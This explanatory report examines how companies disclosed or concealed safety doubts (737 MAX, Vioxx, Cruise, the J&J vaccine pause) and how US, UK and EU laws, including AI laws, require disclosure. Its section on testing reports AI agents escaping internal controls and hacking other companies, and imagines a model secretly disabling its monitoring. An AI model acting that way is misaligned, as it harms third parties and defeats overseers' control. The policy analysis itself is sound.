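A flight the day before the Lion Air crash suggests that better information could have helped the crew. The same aircraft had the same fault, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving. They did so and landed safely. The captain then recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't learn that they had worked.

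### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to a faulty sensor, but neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from a draft, and later said that an unfamiliar term might have confused pilots in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November 2018, after many had asked for more information.

On 3 December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life, killing over 2,900 people, even with the new instructions to pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2019) says the estimate covered 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, although Good Morning America gives the fleet's life as about 45 years. The public learned of the estimate when the committee released it on 11 December 2019, nine months after the second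 crash.

The FAA had let the aircraft keep flying because it expected a fix by July 2019. That decision looks less reckless when the estimated 15 crashes are spread over the fleet's lifetime. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, there would be one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. The fleet was still small, and it flew only about 115 such years between the two crashes. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in that time was little more than 1%.

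The second crash is therefore a reason to think the estimate was far too low. The estimate assumed that only 1% of crews would fail to follow the FAA's instructions, FlightGlobal reports. If 10% failed, the same calculation would give more than 150 crashes. The committee describes three flights on which a bad sensor activated MCAS, and two of them crashed. Three flights are too few to establish a failure rate, and other crews may have coped without reporting the problem, but the 2012 simulator test was a good reason to doubt the 1% assumption. Boeing withheld that test from the FAA, which needed it to judge the danger.

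The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, said the estimate was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. Boeing said its own analysis matched the FAA's conclusions. Dickson nevertheless admitted to Congress that the estimate showed an unacceptable risk.

Earlier disclosure might well have prevented the Lion Air crash, especially if Boeing had also trained pilots to recognise an MCAS failure. This is harder to say about the Ethiopian crash, because Boeing had described MCAS to airlines four months earlier. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the FAA's instructions were insufficient because they didn't explain MCAS or require training on it. The Ethiopian crew did cut power to the tail, but then couldn't move it by hand.

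Publishing the FAA's estimate in December 2018 would have had a better chance of preventing the second crash, because pilots' unions might have refused to fly the aircraft and foreign regulators could have grounded it. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded it after the second crash, before the FAA did.

The Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility under an agreement that postponed prosecution. A jury acquitted the one employee who stood trial. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts that the department found in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, then made a new one in 2025 and asked a judge to drop the charge. The judge dismissed it that November, and the appeals court rejected a challenge by victims'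 families in March 2026.

The court put the cost of the new agreement to Boeing at $1.1 billion. According to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administration's decision to drop Boeing criminal case*, only $243.6 million of this was a new fine. Another $444.5 million went to a fund for victims' families, and Boeing had to spend over $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes. The judge who dropped the charge agreed with the families that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

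### Merck's Vioxx

Boeing hid the existence of MCAS from pilots, whereas Merck published a worrying result about its painkiller Vioxx with a reassuring explanation. Vioxx (rofecoxib), which the FDA approved in 1999, was meant to cause less stomach damage than older arthritis drugs. In the VIGOR trial, Merck compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients. Those taking Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems but about five times as many heart attacks.

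Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so the result could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which had some basis because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot. But if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have been remarkably effective, preventing 80% of heart attacks, to produce a fivefold difference.

*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), by Peter Jüni and colleagues, tested both explanations using other studies. Naproxen appeared to reduce heart attacks by only about 14%. The researchers also combined the Vioxx trials in the order they became available. By the end of 2000, these covered 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and patients on Vioxx were about 2.3 times as likely to have one as those in the comparison groups (plausible range 1.2 to 4.3). The researchers concluded that Merck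 should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

They had the benefit of hindsight, and many of the 52 heart attacks came from VIGOR, so the combined figure was not independent confirmation. But Merck didn't need proof to tell doctors that Vioxx might be causing heart attacks. In *Failing the Public Health*, the cardiologist Topol (2004) described how the company instead reinforced the message that Vioxx did not harm the heart and that naproxen protected it.

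The FDA had the data from the VIGOR trial in 2000, and its advisers discussed the heart attacks publicly in February 2001. But the article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. In 2005 the journal's editors complained that at least two of the article's authors had known about these three well before publication. Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the trial's cut-off date for counting heart problems.

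Another trial, designed to test whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps from coming back, settled the matter. This time Merck compared the drug with a placebo. Topol reports that 3.5% of the patients on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on the placebo, or about one extra case for every 60 patients. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug in September 2004.

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. David Graham, an FDA scientist, told the US Senate that his team's study implied nearly 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, according to a copy of the testimony on BeyondTHC. He thought that number was far too low, and that the risks found in Merck's trials implied between 88,000 and 139,000 cases. Graham multiplied an estimated risk by the number of people who had taken the drug, so a modest difference in the risk changed the total by tens of thousands.

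A prompt and prominent statement that Vioxx might multiply the risk of a heart attack could have persuaded many patients with heart disease to take something else, though it would not necessarily have prevented most of this harm. The FDA added information about heart attacks to the label in 2002, and Graham testified that the change had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed high doses. But by then doctors had heard for two years that naproxen explained the result.

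Merck could also have run a trial designed to answer the question. The polyp trial took about three years to produce a clear answer, so a similar one starting in 2001 would not have finished much before 2004. A trial in patients with heart disease would probably have been faster, because they have more heart attacks, but it would have been harder to justify to them. Combining the results of the existing trials was the quickest step and put nobody in further danger.

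### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), withheld information about something that had already happened, the crash described earlier in which one of its robotaxis dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise said the car had mistaken its collision with her for a side impact and so had pulled forward.

Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators. According to the blogger Dan Luu's notes on the firm's report, the company's leaders and more than 100 other employees knew about the dragging by the next morning and planned to disclose it by playing regulators the full video. Fortune (2024) reports that connection problems sometimes stopped the video from playing, and that Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". Even officials who saw the whole video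 may have missed the dragging. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) cites two people familiar with the recording who said it was easy to miss.

Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators, but its investigation had limits. The firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Smith also noted that Cruise mentioned the dragging to the federal road safety regulator in a report due 30 days after the crash. Cruise's earlier written reports had omitted it.

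California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, partly because of what the company had failed to disclose. Three penalties followed in 2024:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator
- a $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

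Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and cost needed to expand.

Telling regulators sooner could have protected people other than the pedestrian, who was already injured, because the crash revealed a fault that every Cruise car shared. The company later recalled the software in 950 cars and estimated that a similar crash might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. On that estimate, each million miles the fleet drove before regulators understood the problem carried a 1% to 10% chance of another such crash. The wide range shows how little Cruise knew about the danger, which regulators could not ask about until they knew that the car had dragged somebody.

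Being candid might not have saved Cruise's business, because California also considered the cars unsafe and GM was already losing a great deal of money on them. But Cruise would have avoided the criminal charge and had a better claim to be trusted when it asked to return to the road. Less than a month before the crash, Widen and Koopman had warned that robotaxi companies were repeating the mistakes of American railroads, which had lost public goodwill partly by investigating accidents in secret.

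### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that the United States pause its use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine while they investigated a rare blood clot in the brain. Advisory Board (2021) reports that the agencies knew of six cases among about 6.8 million people vaccinated with it. They did not know whether the vaccine was responsible, how many cases doctors had missed or who was most at risk. They announced both figures and said they were acting "out of an abundance of caution".

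The announcement was useful straight away. Heparin, the usual treatment for blood clots, could be dangerous for these patients, and doctors needed to know this before they saw the next one. Officials lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

The main argument against the pause was that it might frighten people away from vaccination altogether. CDC's *Population-Level Risk-Benefit Analysis* estimated that resuming vaccination of all adults at the earlier rate would give the vaccine to 17.5 million people, prevent 882 to 2,226 deaths from COVID-19 and cause 45 cases of clotting. That is 50 to 127 deaths prevented and two or three cases of clotting per million people vaccinated. If the pause persuaded even a million people to go without any vaccine, it could easily have caused more deaths than it prevented.

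Researchers disagreed about whether the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause harmed attitudes towards vaccination. Northwestern University (2021) reported a survey of more than 18,750 people, carried out between 1 and 26 April, which found no harm. Slightly more unvaccinated people became favourable towards vaccination immediately after the pause. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* also found no effect on people's intentions, but it came from the same group of universities, so it isn't independent support.

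Other surveys were less reassuring. In one by Mishra and Dexter, summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 48% of 557 unvaccinated adults said the pause had reduced their confidence in the vaccine's safety. In *COVID-19 vaccination preferences during a pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine administration* (2023), 61% of unvaccinated people who had heard about the clots wanted no vaccine of any kind, compared with about 41% of those who hadn't, a figure inferred from the survey's other results. But people who already distrusted vaccines may have paid more attention to bad news about them, so the difference doesn't show that the news changed anybody's mind.

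These findings are easier to reconcile if people lost confidence mainly in one vaccine. SurveyMonkey's *Poll* found that in one group of respondents, willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 33% to 17% within a week, while the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines became slightly more popular. Among adults overall, the share who refused vaccination rose from 18% in early March to 21%, but the share who were unsure fell from 18% to 13%, so the combined share fell slightly. Switching vaccines was a sensible response to the announcement, at least for people who could easily get a different one.

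Daily vaccinations in the United States began to fall at about the time of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations, but the COVID States Project thought a more likely cause was that most people eager for a vaccine had already had one. The whole country paused at once, so researchers could not compare affected states with unaffected ones. Jacobson (2021), in *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence*, reviewed the polls a month later and called the evidence mixed. A large loss of confidence in all vaccines seems unlikely, but the surveys could have missed a small one, which could still have led to deaths.

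None of this research separates the effect of the announcement from that of the pause. Officials could have published the six cases and let people keep using the vaccine with a warning, which might have alarmed them less. Wording also mattered. Mishra and Dexter showed people official material that mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots, and 58% guessed there had been 100 or more. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which vague warnings reduced trust more than precise figures did.

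The officials' doubt proved justified. By March 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases of this kind of clotting, nine of them fatal, and the FDA soon restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take a different one.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What outsiders already had | What they lacked | Would earlier disclosure have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | The FAA knew that MCAS existed | Pilots did not know about MCAS, and the FAA apparently did not know about the slow test pilot | Probably, if it had led to training or a grounding |
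| Vioxx | The FDA had the trial data | Doctors lacked a plain warning that the drug might cause heart attacks | Probably, though the later change to the label did little |
| Cruise | Regulators had seen or later received the video | Nobody had pointed out the dragging to them | Not for the victim, but possibly for other road users and the company |
| Vaccine pause | Everyone had the number of cases and doses | Nobody yet knew how large the risk was | Officials disclosed early, and doctors could treat later patients correctly |

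Boeing, Merck and Cruise each gave regulators some of the relevant information but did not explain why it was worrying. Boeing provided a system's name, Merck a table of heart attacks and Cruise a video. Someone who already understood the problem might have found it in that material, but a busy official had little reason to look.

Regulators also contributed to two of the failures. Disclosure to a regulator protects people only if the regulator acts on the information or passes it on. The FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual and kept its own crash estimate private, and the FDA took until 2002 to change the label on Vioxx.

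### Why the cases can't show how often concealment ends badly

Disasters lead to investigations, and investigators find concealed doubts. If a company hides a doubt and no disaster follows, nobody has much reason to search its emails. Suppose companies conceal 1,000 doubts and 20 of them are followed by disaster. Investigators uncover all 20, and whistleblowers reveal five of the others. The public record then contains 25 concealed doubts, 80% of which were followed by disaster, compared with 2% of all the doubts companies concealed.

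The Lion Air aircraft's flight on the day before the crash shows how the record can be incomplete. The crew survived the same failure that killed 189 people the next day, but the captain didn't write in the log how they had done it. If a mechanic had replaced the sensor overnight, investigators might never have examined that flight.

The record can also leave out concealment that did great harm. Heart attacks are so common that no doctor could have noticed one extra case among 60 patients. Without the polyp trial, Vioxx might have stayed on sale for years, and Merck's explanation of VIGOR might now look like a reasonable judgement.

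Announced doubts, by contrast, are public whether or not they prove justified, so false alarms are easier to find than cases of concealment that did no harm. The vaccine pause is a favourable example of announcing doubts because the danger was real and other vaccines were available. Bendectin is a less favourable example. Its maker withdrew the morning sickness drug although research did not show that it caused birth defects.

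These cases are therefore good evidence of how concealment can cause harm, but not of how often it does. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose companies at random, including many that never had an accident, and read their internal records to find out which doubts they had kept quiet and what came of those doubts.

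## What does the law require developers to disclose?

No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS. In 2020 Congress closed part of that gap by requiring makers of airliners to give the FAA details of any system that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. Developers of most other risky technologies have no duty this specific.

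Disclosure laws usually apply once a company knows of a hazard or somebody has been hurt. A company seldom has to disclose that it doesn't know how safe its system is, unless it makes a claim about safety or needs an official's permission.

### Hazards a company knows about, or should

American courts can treat a product as defective if its maker failed to give a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk. A maker can be liable even if it didn't know about the risk. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), brought by a worker who had installed asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had to test their products. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991) that a maker is liable for failing to warn only if the risk was known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available,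 when it sold the product.

A developer would struggle to argue today that trouble with yellow raincoats was unknowable, since Koopman's team found it by testing. The doctrine therefore partly provides the duty to investigate that Wendy Wagner wanted. But it applies only after an injury, and the victim generally has to show that a warning would have prevented that injury.

Bystanders can sue too. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car swerved into oncoming traffic, apparently because its drive shaft had come loose, and California's Supreme Court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer. The court thought bystanders needed more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a car before choosing it. Warnings rarely provide that protection, because bystanders seldom see them. A warning helps a pedestrian only if it changes what the driver does, and a robotaxi has no driver.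 Someone hit by a robotaxi would usually do better to argue that its design was defective or that the company ran it negligently.

A new EU directive on product liability covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company is sued and refuses to hand over relevant evidence, courts can presume that its product was defective.

American carmakers also have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, within five working days of deciding that a defect exists. They must then tell owners and fix the fault for free. Cruise recalled its 950 cars under these rules. An engineer's unresolved doubt doesn't trigger the five-day deadline, although NHTSA can penalise a company that puts off an obvious decision.

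### Reporting before anyone has proved harm

Chemical companies must report a substantial risk before it is proven. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical in the United States. They must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. Under the agency's guidance, they generally have 30 days and should not wait for conclusive evidence.

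The EPA applied this rule to DuPont over PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. In 1981 the company had found signs that PFOA passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The EPA argued that DuPont should have reported this finding, even though it didn't prove that PFOA had harmed any baby. DuPont settled this and related claims in 2005 for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million in environmental projects, without admitting liability.

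A similar rule for driverless cars would require a developer to report tests suggesting that its cars failed to detect road workers at dusk, even if the cars had never hit one. It would still share two weaknesses with Section 8(e). Section 8(e) doesn't require companies to run tests, so a company that runs none has nothing to report. Companies can also ignore the reporting requirement. When the EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports in the 1990s, companies submitted more than 10,000 studies.

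### Claims to investors and customers

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe the material risks of investing in them. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. An unlikely fault can therefore be material if it would ground an entire fleet.

Weak evidence of harm can also be material to investors. The maker of Zicam, a cold remedy, received reports that users had lost their sense of smell, and told investors that claims linking the product to such losses were unfounded. It later argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, but the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) that they could be material anyway.

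Opinions can mislead investors as well. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a company may break the law by stating a sincere opinion in a share registration document if it leaves out important facts about how little it did to check that opinion. "We believe our cars are safer than human drivers" could be misleading if the company had never made the comparison. Vaguer phrases, like Aurora's "sufficiently safe", are harder to challenge because courts often dismiss them as puffery that no reasonable investor would rely on.

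Securities law protects investors' money, so it is less useful to everyone else. Twenty deaths might be immaterial to a very large company with good insurance. Private companies don't have to file these reports. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak.

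The Federal Trade Commission, which polices what companies tell consumers, expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company that calls its car safer than a human driver without adequate evidence can therefore break the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

The FTC can also act when a company stays silent about a risk, but its authority to do so is narrower. International Harvester knew that hot fuel could spray from some of its tractors when the driver loosened the fuel cap. In 1984 the FTC decided that the company's silence was not deceptive, because people can have mistaken ideas about countless features of a product. It found the silence unfair, however, because the danger was serious and users couldn't reasonably have discovered it. That reasoning depends on the company knowing about the hazard. The FTC also usually has to obtain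 an order against a company before it can seek fines, which can then exceed $50,000 per violation.

### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the main federal disclosure rule for automated driving. It took effect in June 2025 and covers named manufacturers and operators of driverless systems and of driver assistance systems that both steer and control speed. They must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, and do so within five days of hearing about it if:

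- somebody died or went to hospital
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag inflated
- a vehicle needed towing, if a driverless system was involved.

Operators of driverless systems also report many less serious crashes every month, including those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage.

An allegation of a crash is enough to start the reporting period, so companies can't delay by saying they are still checking the facts. A company that lacks some of the information must explain why and send the rest later. This requirement only covers uncertainty about a crash, so a developer that has never tested its cars in floods has nothing to report until one of them crashes.

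Filing a report costs far less than the potential penalty for failing to file one. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* cites the regulator's estimate that each report takes about two hours at $126.29 an hour, or roughly $250. Failing to report can bring a penalty of $27,874 a day, so withholding a single report for a year could cost about $10 million. The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is about $139 million.

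NHTSA can also demand other information. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla had not needed approval first. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) required the company to explain under oath, by the end of the month, how it had decided that the Cybercab met federal safety standards. The order warned that falsifying or withholding information could lead to up to 15 years in prison. Under the statute, that sentence applies only to people who intend to mislead the regulator about defects that have killed or seriously injured someone.

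### Tesla's confidentiality claims

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but lets companies claim three parts as confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. When these are withheld, outsiders can count crashes but often can't tell whether the software contributed to them.

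Tesla makes this claim far more than other carmakers. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an investigation by Electrek, a news site critical of Tesla's secrecy, found that the company had redacted 99.9% of its written accounts of driver assistance crashes, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports of such crashes, about 85% of the industry's total, although Electrek believes Tesla's customers also drive the most miles with these systems.

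Electrek used the remaining details, such as the time, city and type of car, to match reports with local news stories. By October 2026 it had identified nine fatal crashes that had not been publicly connected with driver assistance. In Clute, Texas, police had suggested that a driver might have had a medical emergency. Tesla's report showed that the system had been on and the car had been travelling at 104 miles per hour. This doesn't show that the system caused the crash, since it may have been on for only part of the 30 seconds before impact. The redacted account might have shown whether it did.

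*The Washington Post* sued for the missing information. Tesla objected that competitors could use it to "assess the efficacy" of its technology, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. A federal judge mostly sided with the company. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge found the written accounts and version data confidential, but was not convinced that releasing the information about operating conditions would cause harm.

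The case was about the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information, which does not require weighing the harm to a company against the public's interest in safety. A company can therefore keep its account of a crash secret because it would show rivals how well the system works, even though other road users want to know the same thing. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) asked the regulator to reconsider, arguing that the accounts help researchers and the public understand how crashes happen.

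The other carmakers' reports suggest that companies can describe a crash without revealing a design. In May 2026, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reported that Tesla had removed the redactions from all its own accounts of crashes involving its driverless system. Most of the crashes were not the system's fault, so the redactions had also hidden evidence in Tesla's favour.

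### Britain's offence of withholding safety information

Britain has chosen to approve driverless vehicles before release. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". The government must also publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than matching the average driver.

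Section 24 makes it a crime for a company to give the government false or misleading information relevant to the safety of its vehicles, or to fail to provide relevant safety information when a regulation or official notice requires it. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Suppose a company truthfully said its cars had performed well in heavy rain but didn't mention that they had driven only 40 miles in it. The company could be guilty, because the short distance would affect a reasonable observer's assessment.

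Prosecutors wouldn't need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The company could defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Senior managers who agreed to the offence would also be guilty. The employee responsible for the information would be guilty too, unless that person could prove similar care.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Companies could therefore face punishment for concealing a danger even if nobody was hurt.

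Under the Act, a company that nobody has asked about snow still commits no offence by not mentioning it, unless the omission makes something else it said misleading. How much companies must disclose will depend largely on whether the regulations require them to list the conditions they haven't tested. The information would go to the government, with no general duty to publish it.

These offences had not come into force by the summer of 2026, and the government aims to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a permit scheme for automated passenger services began in May, and that a pilot service was expected to carry its first passengers later that year. Robotaxis could therefore be carrying people in Britain before withholding safety information becomes an offence. From 7 January 2027, companies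 will not be allowed to market a vehicle in Britain as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has approved or listed it as able to drive itself.

### AI laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" AI models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places most of the duties on large developers (annual revenue above $500 million). They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

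The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot whose advice contributed to one suicide a week would fall outside the definition even after more than 50 deaths, because each death would be a separate incident.

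Developers don't have to state how confident they are in their assessments or list what they didn't test. The law prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reports a low risk without mentioning that testers had only three days could break this rule, though it might argue that three days of testing was a reasonable basis for the statement.

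California's redaction rules are better for readers than NHTSA's. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require an official to read that version, so the developer's reasons for redacting may go unchecked.

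Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The public can't request either kind of report, although the office will publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 2027. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of their annual revenue, but the law sets no fine for smaller developers.

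New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments the governor signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As in California, large developers will have to publish frameworks and reports on their models. Pozza, Scott and White note that developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

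A report filed after 72 hours will often be incomplete. The governor agreed in the signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that when somebody else has modified a model, the original developer "may describe limitations" on its knowledge of the incident. This permits the developer to admit uncertainty in that situation but does not require it. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write further rules, which could ask for more disclosure.

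Unlike California's law, New York's does not protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both laws could be short-lived, because the Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace state rules.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more models than either state law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, developers of new models that pose systemic risk have had to evaluate them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The death of one person can count as a serious incident. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million,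 whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the European Commission how they do so.

The code's safety chapter comes closer than any American rule to requiring developers to state their uncertainty. A signatory must normally send the AI Office a report by the time it releases a model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must describe the company's safety margins, which have to allow for the possibility that its tests missed some of what the model can do. It must also identify foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold.

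Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. European officials may therefore learn about doubts that a developer has not disclosed to its users.

### Alarming behaviour found in testing

In July 2026, OpenAI said that rogue AI agents had got past its internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic later reported that some of its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella (2026) asked in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* whether American law requires companies to reveal such events.

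US federal law appears to impose no general duty on developers to disclose safety uncertainty before deploying risky systems. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state has rules about leaks of personal data. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public if there has been no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers, and no industry-specific rule applies.

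California's law narrows this gap only slightly. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. If a model secretly switched off its monitoring during ordinary work, the developer might have to report it to state officials, but the report would be confidential. The developer wouldn't have to report the same behavior as an incident if it happened in a test designed to see whether the model would do it.

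That exclusion makes sense because researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour all the time, and officials couldn't read a report on every case. But such a test may provide the earliest evidence that a model is dangerous. A large developer would have to include the result in its published summary only if it formed part of a catastrophic risk assessment and the company later released the model. Before the release, the public might hear nothing, even if the company's staff used the model every day.

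A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Congress could keep the number of reports manageable by following Section 8(e), which requires them only when the evidence reasonably supports the conclusion that there is a substantial risk. A model that lied once in a contrived test might not meet that standard, but one that repeatedly hid its actions in realistic conditions probably would.

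| Rule and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Who is told | Treatment of uncertainty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US product liability (in force) | A hazard the maker knew or should have known about | Users | Covers risks that testing would have revealed | Damages, after an injury |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) (in force) | Evidence of a substantial risk | EPA | Companies must report before they have proof | About $50,000 a day |
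| US securities law (in force) | Material risk to investors, or a misleading statement | Investors and the public | Weak evidence can be material | Damages, fines and, for deliberate fraud, prison |
| FTC Act (in force) | A deceptive claim, or unfair silence about a hazard | Consumers | Claims need a reasonable basis | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| NHTSA crash reporting order (in force) | A crash | NHTSA, which publishes redacted reports | Covers gaps in knowledge about the crash only | $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million |
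| UK Automated Vehicles Act, sections 24–25 (expected in 2027) | Misleading the government, or failing to provide required information | UK government | Covers anything that would affect a reasonable observer's view of safety | 5 years in prison, or 14 after a related death or serious injury |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Release of a model, internal use or an incident | The public, and state officials in confidence | No duty to state it, but misleading statements are illegal | $1 million per violation |
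| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Release of a model or an incident | The public and state officials | Developers may state the limits of their knowledge about modified models | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force; code voluntary) | Release of a model or a serious incident | AI Office, with some public summaries | Signatories must allow for it in their safety margins | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

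## How openly do AI developers report what they do not know?

Few laws require an AI developer to say how unsure it is about a model's safety, but the largest developers publish a good deal on the subject anyway. Their documents have different names and purposes:

- A safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company would then need.
- A system card, which Google calls a model card, describes how the company tested one model and what it found.
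- A risk report argues that the risk from a company's models is acceptable, and is the closest of these to a safety case.

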